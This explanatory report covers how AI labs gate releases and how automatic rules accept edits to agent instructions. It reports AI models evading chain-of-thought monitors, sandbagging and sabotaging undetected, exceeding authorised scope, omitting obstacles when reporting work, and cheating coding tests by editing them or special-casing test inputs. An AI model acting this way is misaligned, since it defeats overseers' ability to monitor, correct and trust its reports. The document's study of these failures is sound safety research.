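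OpenAI has published alignment results for Astra without saying which of them count towards the blocking decision. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes one test based on the Hugging Face incident. Researchers gave models the hardest tasks from the same cybersecurity evaluation and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. With the usual safeguards switched off, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests simulating that environment, and Astra never did. In another test, an automatic reviewer had just refused a model permission for an action, and Astra never tried to get round the refusal.

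Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that not observing failures doesn't show that a model is reliable in other settings. It also pointed to evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, it can pass a blocking evaluation and still misbehave in real use. The system card's account of internal deployment includes no pass mark and no rule on whether anyone may waive a failure, so outsiders can't tell how strict the blocking evaluation is.

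OpenAI also accepted a known regression when it released Astra. The company monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests undetected and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks that the monitors missed.

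OpenAI's case for releasing it anyway was that Astra misbehaves less often. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The trade-off is easy to write down. If a model misbehaves in a share *p* of its tasks and the monitors miss a share *m* of those cases, the rate of undetected misbehaviour is

*u* = *p* × *m*.

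Halving *p* reduces *u* only if *m* less than doubles. The number of flags does not measure *p* directly, because a flag requires both misbehaviour and detection. If the flagging relied on the model's written reasoning, the number could have fallen partly because the model revealed less in that reasoning. But OpenAI saw the evasion mostly when it had instructed the model to evade, which ordinary users seldom do. The company disclosed the regression prominently but published no limit on how much monitorability it would accept losing in a later version.

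### GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI did not release

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it had dropped the plan. The Wall Street Journal first reported this, and most of the detail comes from its interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems.

Jain said the new model showed less "model laziness", including the tendency to give up when a task became hard, NDTV Profit reported. But it had got worse at staying within the scope of what a user had authorised and at reporting honestly on its own work. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain on the decision: "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off." Jain added that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

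The improvement and the loss may be related. Suppose the shop's agent needs a customer's order history but has no access to the file. It could give up and leave the customer waiting, but a persistent agent would look for another way to get the history, which might help the customer or breach the agent's permissions. Training that rewards a model for finishing hard tasks could encourage both helpful workarounds and breaches. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* likewise describes a choice between persistence and staying within authorised limits. OpenAI has not published evidence of a causal link between the improvement and the loss, and the trouble with honest reporting would need further explanation.

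The claims about GPT-6.1 Astra do not all have the same backing.

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI dropped the October release | OpenAI |
| The model fell short on scope and on reporting its work | OpenAI, through Jain |
| It gave up less easily on hard tasks | Jain, speaking to the Journal |
| It did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations | Jain, as the press relayed it |
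| It was more deceptive and sometimes misreported its actions | Press accounts of internal tests |
| It tried to use outside tools when that was unsafe | Press accounts of internal tests |

No scores or pass marks appear to be public, and Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the Journal's report did not name the two evaluations. OpenAI usually publishes such results in a system card, but its *Deployment safety* pages describe the performance of models it has deployed, and it never deployed this one. So an outsider can't tell whether Jain's "bar" was a fixed threshold that GPT-6.1 Astra missed or a judgment managers made after looking at mixed results.

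Several reports on the decision also mentioned a separate incident on 20 September, in which an OpenAI agent bypassed a block on internet access during training. OpenAI told reporters that the incident involved a different model, so it isn't evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra.

The refusal is still good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes give up a release because of how a model behaves. It came a day before the company's annual developer conference, an awkward time to announce that a new product wasn't coming. In April 2025 OpenAI used its deception tests mostly to track progress, but 17 months later a failure to report honestly helped to stop a launch. That change fits the promise the company made after GPT-4o. However, the refusal also followed a summer of widely reported security incidents, and OpenAI might have been less cautious without them.

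OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says the model is meant for complex professional projects, and that OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. The blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the safety summary OpenAI published with the model. According to the summary, GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model released alongside it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

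OpenAI released a model with a measured loss in honest reporting two months after it had held one back partly for the same kind of fault. The two decisions may be consistent, because the loss could be smaller in GPT-6.2 Astra, and the new model roughly matched its predecessor on most other alignment tests, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra had also fallen short on scope. Without figures for GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody outside the company can check whether the decisions are consistent. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception", so the company at least considers the problem worth measuring.

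OpenAI handled another loss differently. Both new models had become easier to jailbreak, or trick into giving forbidden help, and the company adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests before releasing them. thezvi considers this only a partial repair. He is also sceptical of the steady alignment scores. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning. He argues that evaluations become more misleading as models improve, so alignment may decline while the score stays the same. He has inferred this rather than measured it, but it is a serious problem for any gate that compares a candidate's score with the baseline's.

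### Who approves a release

Both companies have written rules for deciding whether a powerful model is safe enough to release. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision. A committee of the board oversees these decisions. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision together. Both companies revise these documents, so the 2025 rules may not describe who approved a particular model in 2026.

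The companies' own accounts of their releases don't establish who approved them. Before launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described several delays to the model's development while staff strengthened its safeguards. It announced that "we believe" the safeguards were sufficient under the Preparedness Framework, but didn't name the person who had made that judgement. Jain explained the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, but may not have made it.

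A larger problem is that these rules mainly cover severe harm, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They don't clearly cover a sycophantic chat model or a coding agent that thinks for less time. The two regressions that the companies have documented most fully were therefore product decisions, and the companies did not name an approver in either post-mortem. In 2025 OpenAI promised to approve model behaviour explicitly for every launch, but it did not say who would give that approval or whether that person could refuse a launch that the rest of the company wanted.

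## Agents that edit their own instructions: what an automatic rule lets through

OpenAI and Anthropic misjudged some of their releases, but people at both companies made the decisions. In some newer systems, software proposes a change to an AI agent's written instructions, tests the new version and installs it if it passes, all without anyone's approval. A common rule is to keep any edit that raises the average score on a set of test tasks. This rule can accept an edit that makes the agent fail tasks it used to solve, or one that scored well only by luck.

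### How an agent rewrites its instructions

Researchers call the instruction document a skill. It covers which sources to consult, how to use the agent's tools and how to present answers. The agent reads it before each task, so editing it changes what the agent does without retraining the model. At the shop, the skill would include instructions for handling a refund request.

Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *SkillOpt*, describe a widely tested way to automate the editing. Their program divides the available tasks into three sets, by default 20% for training, 10% for choosing between versions (the validation tasks) and 70% for a final test. It then repeats four steps:

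1. The agent attempts a batch of training tasks with the current document.
2. A second AI model, the optimiser, reads the records of successes and failures and suggests additions, deletions and replacements.
3. The optimiser ranks the suggestions and applies at most four, so that one round can't rewrite the whole document.
4. The agent attempts the validation tasks with the edited document. The program keeps the edit if the score is higher than the current document's. Otherwise it discards the edit and passes a record of the failure to the optimiser.

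Step 4 is the gate, with the current document as the baseline and the edited one as the candidate. It is stricter than some alternatives. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) compares five methods of this kind, some of which save edits without checking performance.

With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as both agent and optimiser, the method raised the average score on six benchmarks from 58.8% with no document to 82.3%, measured on test tasks not used in the editing. The gate passed one to four edits in each run, and the longest final document had about 2,000 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, which a person could read in a few minutes.

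Even so, a high score can hide a loss that matters to users. In the spreadsheet tasks, the grader checked the values in the cells. One run produced a rule that the agent should write calculated values into the sheet even when the user's request mentioned a formula. Those values earn marks from the grader, but a total entered this way won't update if the user later changes one of the numbers.

### Broken tasks and lucky scores

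Suppose the agent attempts the same tasks with the old document and with the new one. Let *w* be the number of tasks it solves only with the new document (wins) and *ℓ* the number it solves only with the old one (losses). The average rises whenever *w* is greater than *ℓ*, so a rule that only requires a higher average accepts an edit that fixes 30 tasks and breaks 29, although many users would notice the difference.

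Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, ran SkillOpt with four models on five benchmarks to measure how much damage the average rule lets through. Accepted edits broke between 2.4% and 45.6% of already solved tasks. On questions about office documents, they broke at least 38.7% with every model.

Some of these losses may be noise, because a model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next with the same instructions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such noise may remain in their comparison, but they don't report how many solved tasks the model would fail on a second attempt with an unedited document. Without that figure, it is hard to tell how much of the 45.6% the edits caused.

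Luck also affects which edits the rule keeps. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimated value is, on average, worth less than its estimate, even when the individual estimates are unbiased. Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85, because choosing the highest favours an option whose error happened to be positive.

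The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed this when they corrected some of the paper's figures. This kind of loop is especially prone to the curse because small edits to one document are likely to have similar true values, and the validation set is often small.

A useless edit that changes the results of 16 validation tasks, each equally likely to be a win or a loss, has a 40% chance of producing more wins than losses. If the optimiser proposes five such edits with independent results, the average rule has a 92% chance of accepting at least one. The score recorded for an accepted edit will also overstate its quality, because the rule used that same score to accept it.

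### Gains that shrink on new tasks

*Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (Piao, Wang and Chen, 2026) reports a separate experiment on how much of an agent's improvement carries over from its training tasks to new ones. The experiment compared SkillOpt, four other methods of repeated editing, and a document that a model wrote once and never changed, using the same model and agent on six benchmarks. Of the 36 results, 21 showed an improvement on the training tasks. Only five of these kept the whole gain on new tasks of the same kind, while thirteen kept part of it and three kept none. In 10 of the 36 results, the agent did worse on new tasks than with no document.

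Another reason, besides luck, is that an optimiser writes its edits in response to particular failures and may turn a repair for one task into a rule for all of them. In one SkillOpt run, the document included an instruction to create a summary file when the task required one. A later edit extended this to every task, and the training score rose by five points while the test score fell by five. An earlier edit in the same run, which added general checks on the output, raised the training score by only 2.5 points but the test score by 10. With 40 test tasks, five points is two tasks, so these edits illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

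Yang and colleagues are more optimistic about SkillOpt. They conclude that its gate tends to choose documents that also work on new tasks, and their large test gains support this conclusion. In Piao and colleagues' experiment, which used a different model for every step, SkillOpt was the best of the existing methods on two of the six benchmarks. The two papers don't necessarily conflict, since an edit can help with new tasks and still help less than its training score suggested.

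Reading a proposed edit may not be enough to tell whether it is bad. Piao and colleagues had an AI model read 45 proposed edits, without seeing any results, and estimate how likely each was to repair or break a task. The correlation between its predictions and the actual change in test score was 0.39 for the spreadsheet edits and about zero for edits about programming in the language R. The model did much better with finished documents, giving the higher rating to the document with the higher test score in 108 of 126 pairs.

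Piao and colleagues didn't test human readers, who might do better, especially if they know the work. But the summary-file edit looks like harmless tidying, and a busy approver could easily let it through. The gate in SkillOpt passed so few edits per run that a person could approve or reject each one. That person should see which tasks the edit repaired and broke, as well as its wording.

### Counting losses separately

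SAGE leaves SkillOpt's optimiser in place and replaces the gate. The agent runs the old and new documents on identical validation tasks, and the gate accepts the edit only if it meets three conditions:

1. *w* − λ*ℓ* > 0
2. *p* < α
3. *ℓ*/*n* ≤ τ

The penalty weight λ (lambda) is the number of repairs needed to make up for one broken task, and it is at least one. The value *p* comes from a statistical test of whether the wins are convincing, and α sets how convincing they must be. In the last condition, *n* is the number of tasks the old document solved, and τ is the largest share of them that an edit may break.

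The statistical test ignores tasks on which the two documents had the same result, leaving *m* = *w* + *ℓ* tasks. Suppose a share *q* of such tasks are wins in the long run. The edit is then worth *q* − λ(1 − *q*) for each changed task, which is positive only when

*q* > λ/(1 + λ).

With λ = 1, more than half of the changed tasks must be wins. With λ = 2, it is more than two-thirds. The test assumes that the edit only breaks even and calculates how often it would still do as well as it did:

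*p* = Pr[Bin(*m*, λ/(1 + λ)) ≥ *w*].

Here Bin(*m*, *q*) is the number of heads in *m* tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability *q*. The paper's printed formula has a strict inequality, which leaves out the case of exactly *w* wins. But the paper also gives *p* = 1 when no task changes, which is true only if the formula includes this case. With λ = 1, the test is the exact McNemar test, a standard way to compare two treatments on the same subjects.

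Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 validation tasks with its current instruction document. With an edited version, it solves 12 of the 40 tasks it had failed but fails 4 of the 60 it had solved, for a total of 68. The average rule accepts the edit, while SAGE's decision depends on λ.

| | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gain, *w* − λ*ℓ* | 8 | 4 |
| Break-even share of wins | 50% | 67% |
| Actual share of wins | 75% | 75% |
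| *p* | 0.038 | 0.34 |
| Decision with α = 0.05 | Accept | Refuse |

With λ = 2, the weighted gain is still positive, but an edit that only broke even would get 12 or more wins out of 16 about a third of the time. The cap could also stop this edit, which broke 4 of 60 solved tasks, or 6.7%. A cap of 5% would reject it under either value of λ. However, the cap uses only the observed losses, and the true rate could be higher. Some stricter tests require evidence that the true loss is small.

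The test makes the gate much harder to pass, particularly when an edit breaks something. Leaving the cap aside, an edit needs the following number of repairs if α is 0.05:

| Tasks broken | Average rule | SAGE, λ = 1 | SAGE, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 15 |
| 4 | 5 | 12 | 21 |

This caution also blocks good edits. An edit that repairs four tasks and breaks none fails even with λ = 1, because four wins in a row could too easily happen by chance. If an edit changes the results of 16 tasks, and each change has a 75% chance of being an improvement, the gate with λ = 1 will still refuse it 37% of the time. More validation tasks would help, but each one takes computing time, and Piao and colleagues had 20 for most of their benchmarks.

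The chance that at least one useless edit passes the gate also rises with the number of edits the optimiser proposes. With λ = 1, a useless edit that changes 16 tasks has a 3.8% chance of passing, compared with 40% under the average rule. If the optimiser proposes 20 such edits with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is 54%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their test limits the error rate of a single comparison, not of a whole run.

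Another remedy for the optimizer's curse is to shrink every estimate towards the average before choosing. Wang and colleagues argue that this works poorly here because the program tests all the edits on the same tasks. An unusually easy set of tasks raises all the scores together, which makes it hard to estimate how much to shrink them. Reducing the error in each score also doesn't guarantee a better ranking. Comparing the two documents task by task avoids the problem, since both are tested on tasks of the same difficulty.

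### What happened when SAGE replaced the average rule

Wang and colleagues compared the two gates on DeepSeek-V4-flash, GLM-5.2, MiniMax-M3 and Qwen3.6, using the same optimiser and the same number of proposed edits and tokens for each gate. The figures below are their results averaged over the four models.

| Benchmark | Solved tasks broken, average rule | Solved tasks broken, SAGE | Final score, average rule | Final score, SAGE |
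|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMath (advanced mathematics) | 34.8% | 0% | 36.9 | 52.3 |
| SpreadsheetBench (editing spreadsheets) | 17.4% | 0% | 51.7 | 54.3 |
| SearchQA (factual questions) | 4.0% | 2.5% | 77.2 | 83.2 |
| OfficeQA (questions about documents) | 41.5% | 0% | 39.4 | 52.2 |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 5.9% | 2.9% | 67.7 | 74.5 |

SAGE broke a smaller share of solved tasks in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and an equal share in the other. Its final score was higher in all 20, by 8.73 points on average. A gate that accepts fewer edits can produce a better final document because later edits build on earlier ones, so a bad edit leaves the optimiser working on a worse document in the following rounds.

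A version of SAGE without the statistical test gained 6.20 points over the average rule, and adding the test gained another 2.53. So about 70% of the improvement came from how the gate treated losses. That share must have come from making a loss count for more than a win, capping losses, or both, because with λ = 1 and no cap the gate is identical to the average rule, even though it counts wins and losses separately.

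The zeros in the table are less impressive than they look. If Wang and colleagues calculated the rate on the same validation tasks that the gate checks, the low rates are partly a result of the rule itself, because a gate with a cap of zero would always score 0%. They also don't report how many edits each gate accepted. A gate that rejected nearly every edit would break very little, and it could still end with a higher score than the average rule if most of the edits that rule accepted were harmful.

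Wang and colleagues suggest that SAGE helps most where the average rule does the most damage. LiveMath and OfficeQA fit this pattern, but SpreadsheetBench doesn't. The average rule broke 17.4% of solved tasks on SpreadsheetBench, yet SAGE gained only 2.6 points. That is less than half its gain on SearchQA, where the average rule broke 4.0%. Preventing breakages may therefore not fully explain the higher scores.

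There are other reasons for caution. The researchers tuned λ, α and τ on held-out data, whereas the average rule has no such settings, and they don't give the values they chose. They report a single score for each combination, without error bars, though luck alone is unlikely to explain a consistent advantage in 20 combinations. The experiment also covers only tasks with a right or wrong answer, and SAGE would need a different test for tasks scored on a scale.

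### How many repairs one breakage is worth

In the worked example, the edit repaired 12 tasks and broke 4. The gate accepted the same edit when λ was 1 and refused it when λ was 2. Choosing λ means deciding how bad a breakage is, which is a value judgement, like the shop's choice of ratio between refund errors and ordinary errors.

Tuning λ on data can find the setting that leads to the highest score after many rounds of editing, but it doesn't measure how much breakages matter to users. A user who relied on one of the broken tasks may not care about the average after many rounds. If λ = 1 led to the highest score, tuning would select that setting, and breakages would count as no worse than missed repairs even if users disagreed.

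Piao and colleagues handled the choice more openly. Their own editing method uses a gate that gives one broken task the same weight as two repaired ones, a factor they fixed before the runs they reported. They reasoned that users are better off with an unchanged document than with one that breaks tasks that used to work. The factor is still a judgement, but readers can see it and disagree.

Their gate would accept the edit in the example, because 12 − 2 × 4 is positive and the gate requires no statistical test. SAGE with λ = 2 rejects the same edit for lack of evidence. Both gates give a breakage the same weight but allow different risks of error, so choosing α also requires judgement.

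Wang and colleagues justify a higher penalty for breakages partly by arguing that an accepted edit is irreversible. That is true inside the loop, which has no step for returning to an earlier document, but a person could restore an old version in seconds because the document is a short text file and SkillOpt keeps a record of every edit. It is harder to notice the harm and work out which edit caused it. An organisation that could do both quickly might reasonably choose a lower λ.

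A single λ also gives all breakages the same weight, whether they concern opening hours or valid refunds. Piao and colleagues added more specific conditions for a benchmark of clinicians' health questions. An edit had to raise the average score in at least three of five medical specialties and could not lower any specialty's average by more than 0.10 on a 0-to-1 scale. Losses that affected safety carried an extra penalty. Someone who knew the work had to decide which groups of tasks needed protection.

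Once a person has chosen the validation tasks, λ, α and τ, software can apply them to thousands of edits, as long as the optimiser cannot alter the tasks or the settings. That is harder to ensure when the agent can write and run code.

### Why no automatic gate is perfect

A better acceptance rule can reduce mistakes, but no program can eliminate them in general. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simple model. In the model, an agent is a computer program, and an update replaces one program with another. Each program has a true score, which may depend on behaviour that no finite test could fully examine. The acceptance rule, called a gate, is a program that receives the old and new versions and always stops with a decision to accept or reject.

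The proof shows that no gate can be both sound (accepting only true improvements) and complete (accepting all of them).

Let a program's true score be 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. Start with a program *P* that outputs 0, so its score is 0. For any proposed gate, construct a candidate *Q* that runs a copy of the gate on the pair *P* and *Q*. A classical result, Kleene's recursion theorem, guarantees that a program can use its own code in this way. *Q* then does the opposite of what the gate's decision would require:

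- If the gate accepts *Q*, then *Q* outputs 0. It is no better than *P*, so the gate has accepted a non-improvement.
- If the gate rejects *Q*, then *Q* outputs 1. It is better than *P*, so the gate has rejected a true improvement.

The gate is wrong either way, and adding randomness doesn't help. If a gate tossed coins and was right at least two-thirds of the time on every pair, another program could decide every pair correctly by checking all the possible tosses and taking the majority decision. No program can decide every pair correctly, so no such random gate exists. Keeping the gate's code secret makes *Q* harder for an attacker to build, but *Q* still exists.

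Finding one improvement whenever a list of proposals contains one is easier than judging every candidate. Moser and colleagues show that no program can reliably do even this for every possible source of proposals, whether or not it can read the code that generates them.

Moser and colleagues say that their result about gates comes close to restating Rice's theorem of 1953, according to which no program can decide any non-trivial question about what other programs compute. They contribute an exact statement of what this implies for automatic gates. They also stress that the result is worst-case, so people can still build useful gates for restricted purposes.

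One such restriction is a time limit. Suppose a program's score counts only what it does within a fixed number of steps, and the gate considers a fixed number of proposals, each generated within a time limit. The gate can then try every proposal and choose correctly according to that limited score. The trick with *Q* fails because running the gate takes more steps than the score counts, so a candidate that contains a copy of the gate can't finish in time and scores 0.

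Practical loops such as SkillOpt have limits of this kind, so *Q* is not much of a concern. But the limited score can differ from the true score, which is a problem for these loops.

### A test score that rises while quality falls

Moser and colleagues constructed a series of updates in which every update raises the test score and lowers the true score. The construction requires only a test with a time limit, and no trickery by the agent. Their version changes a few tasks per round. The following example shows the same effect with 60 tasks, in larger steps.

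| Version | Right, in time | Right, but too slow | Wrong | Test score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| After update 1 | 10 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| After update 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| After update 3 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The original version solves every task but always runs over the time limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes the agent fast enough to pass ten more tasks but causes it to get ten others wrong. The new errors don't lower the score, because those tasks were already failing for being too slow. By the end, the score has risen to 30, but the agent can solve only half the tasks.

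SAGE would accept all three updates. Each has ten wins and no losses, which gives a *p* of 0.001 with λ = 1 and 0.017 with λ = 2. The cap has no effect because the gate records no broken tasks. Even when a statistical test shows that a rise in the test score is unlikely to be luck, the score may not measure what users need.

Real updates are unlikely to follow such a neat pattern, and Moser and colleagues don't estimate how often anything like it happens. But the time limit represents anything a test leaves out. If the shop's test checks only whether the agent's first reply is polite and prompt, a series of edits could improve that reply while making the refund decisions worse. The spreadsheet rule that replaced formulas with fixed values is a small example from a real run.

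Moser and colleagues recommend keeping the quick test for each round and occasionally running a test with a longer time limit. In the example, a longer test after the first update would reveal the drop from 60 to 50. They leave open how quickly the true score could fall if the optimiser learned to predict when the longer tests would run.

### What the proof implies for human approval

In the general setting, a gate that accepts only improvements must reject some of them. The simplest such gate rejects every change. A more useful kind, from Schmidhuber's 2003 design for a Gödel machine, accepts a change only with a mathematical proof that it is an improvement. This is safe if the proof system is sound, but Moser and colleagues show that any gate of this kind rejects infinitely many improvements.

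An organisation therefore has to choose whether to risk more wrong acceptances or more wrong refusals. Wrong refusals usually do less harm, so a strict gate makes sense for most changes. But a strict gate will also refuse some good edits, which is a reason to allow waivers. Someone can then examine a promising edit that failed for lack of evidence and fund a larger test.

Moser and colleagues point out that the proof applies only to fully automatic gates, so it sets no limit on a gate that consults a person. It also doesn't show that a person would decide any better. People have limited time and evidence too, and a program that could find out whether a reviewer had approved it could behave well only when the reviewer hadn't. In the example with 60 tasks, a reviewer who saw only the test scores would have approved every update.

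A person can improve on the gate by using information the gate doesn't have, such as customers' complaints or knowledge of what the work is for. For the spreadsheet agent, that person might only need to open a finished workbook, change one number and see whether the total changes.

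## Coding agents that change the test instead of the code

SkillOpt and SAGE keep the test tasks out of the optimiser's reach. Coding agents, which write, run and change software over many steps, often have no such barrier. Software tests are small programs that run part of the code and compare the result with the expected one. Developers usually store them alongside the code, where an agent can edit both.

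Suppose one of the shop's tests checks that the refund program rejects a claim made 40 days after delivery. An agent rewrites the program and the test fails. The agent can then repair the program or edit the test to expect a refund. The test passes either way, so a gate that only counts passes gives the same result for both.

### Tests that contradict the task

Such tricks are usually hard to count because a trick and a real solution both pass the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tasks that an agent can pass only by a trick. It takes two established coding benchmarks and changes their tests to contradict the written task. For example, the task might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers while a test requires it to reject 7. The instructions tell the agent to follow the written task if the two conflict, so a correct program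 fails. A model's cheating rate is the share of these tasks it passes, and the ideal rate is zero.

One kind of alteration changed the expected result in a single test. The other added a copy of a test with a different expected result, so the tests contradicted each other as well as the task. An AI model wrote both kinds. For SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from open-source projects, the researchers ran each altered test on the project's own fix and on an empty change, and kept the alteration only if both failed. This left 349 tasks of each kind. They couldn't run this check on the 103 shorter problems from LiveCodeBench, which has no standard solutions.

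Agents could read and edit the tests but had instructions to leave them unchanged, and to stop and explain if a test was flawed. They could submit up to ten times and received feedback on failed tests.

On the SWE-bench tasks with one changed test, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 48% and OpenAI's o3 39%. With contradictory tests, the rates were 54% for GPT-5, 50% for Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3. The models cheated much less on the shorter problems, where GPT-5 cheated on only three of the 103 with one changed test (2.9%). More capable models generally cheated more, although the two newer Claude models cheated less than Sonnet 3.7.

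Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including code that treated the test cases differently from other inputs. A reviewer who looks only for edited test files would miss the other methods.

Automatic reviewers missed many cases too. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models check records of agents' work for cheating. The reviewers caught 86% to 89% of it on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. In one missed case, the task was to stop using outdated database settings. The agent wrote code that still preferred an outdated setting, as the altered test required, and described this as backward compatible. The reviewing model accepted the explanation.

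These rates apply only when a test contradicts the task. If one task in 50 has such a test, and an agent cheats on half of those tasks, it cheats on one task in 100. Zhong and colleagues don't estimate how often real tests contradict their tasks. They also found cheating on the unaltered benchmarks, where an honest solution was possible. They read some of the records that the automatic reviewers had flagged there, and most showed real attempts to cheat.

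### Instructions, locked tests and a way out

Stricter instructions greatly reduced cheating on short problems. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% with loose instructions to 1% with the strictest ones, and o3's fell from more than 85% to 33%. Strict instructions had less effect on SWE-bench, where GPT-5's rate fell from 66% to 54% and Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

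Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but agents solved fewer ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only let agents see them but not edit them. This restored performance on ordinary tasks and worked well for Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but it didn't stop agents from writing code that singled out the test cases.

Allowing several submissions raised the pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on contradictory tests from 33% to 38%, averaged across all the models.

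The most useful result for human approval is that some agents cheated much less when they could hand the task to a person. An agent that found an error in the task could request human intervention, which ended its run at once. With contradictory tests, this option cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Opus 4.1's rate fell much less. The option reduced performance on ordinary tasks only slightly, and Zhong and colleagues recommend it. In a real project, somebody would have to answer the requests, and the experiment didn't measure how long that would take or how many requests would be unnecessary.

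### Results for models released in 2026

*Reward Hacking*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, reports results on the company's own set of impossible coding problems. Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of them with no special instruction and on 20.0% when told not to. The earlier Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% without the instruction and 37.5% with it. These rates aren't comparable with those from ImpossibleBench, because the problems are different. All four rates are multiples of 2.5%, which is consistent with a set of only 40 problems. If so, the gap between 45.0% and 37.5% is three problems and could easily be luck.

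METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much cheating can distort a measurement. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate depended on how METR counted the attempts in which it detected cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
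|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in every row. METR (2026) considers none of the three a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the tests aren't reliable anywhere near 270 hours.

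METR's definition of cheating is broader than editing tests. It includes exploiting faults in the test environment and using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol obtained source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating by Sol at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It didn't publish the rate, and it warned that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect the result. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

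An agent can also pass unaltered tests by looking up an existing repair. SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark built from real faults, allows this because developers have already published the repairs. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain, reports an audit by Cursor, a company that sells a coding agent. The audit found that in 63% of its successful solutions, Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the existing repair instead of working it out. The model's score dropped sharply when Cursor restricted internet access and removed the project's history. An AI agent carried out the audit, so the 63% figure depends on that agent's judgement.

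### How agents treat tests in real projects

Most software projects accept changes through pull requests, which are proposed changes that other developers can review before someone merges them into the project. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 18,375 merged pull requests that showed traces of a coding agent with 95,759 that didn't, all from 391 Java projects.

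Agents might be more common in projects that test differently, so the researchers compared pull requests within each project and adjusted for the size of the pull request. Pull requests involving an agent added tests more often (1.50 to 1.58 times the odds for other pull requests), modified existing tests less often (0.70 to 0.76 times the odds), and deleted tests less often (0.51 to 0.77 times the odds). If people deleted a test in 10% of their pull requests, the rate for pull requests involving an agent would be 5.4% to 7.9%.

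This is good evidence that agents don't routinely delete tests to get their work accepted, but it doesn't show that they never do. The study covers only merged pull requests, so it leaves out any that reviewers rejected because of test changes. People also worked on many of the agent-supported pull requests and may have restored a test before merging. Counting edits also doesn't reveal why someone made them, and people often have good reason to delete a test. According to an older study that Milanese and colleagues cite, when a test fails after a change, developers delete it more often than they repair it, usually because the code it tested no longer exists.

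Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, found a less reassuring pattern in a group of Java pull requests where the test changes covered no more of the agent's new code than the old tests had, even though some of it remained untested. Agents deleted 82 tests there and added 31. The group contained fewer than 41 pull requests, so one or two large clean-ups could account for much of the difference.

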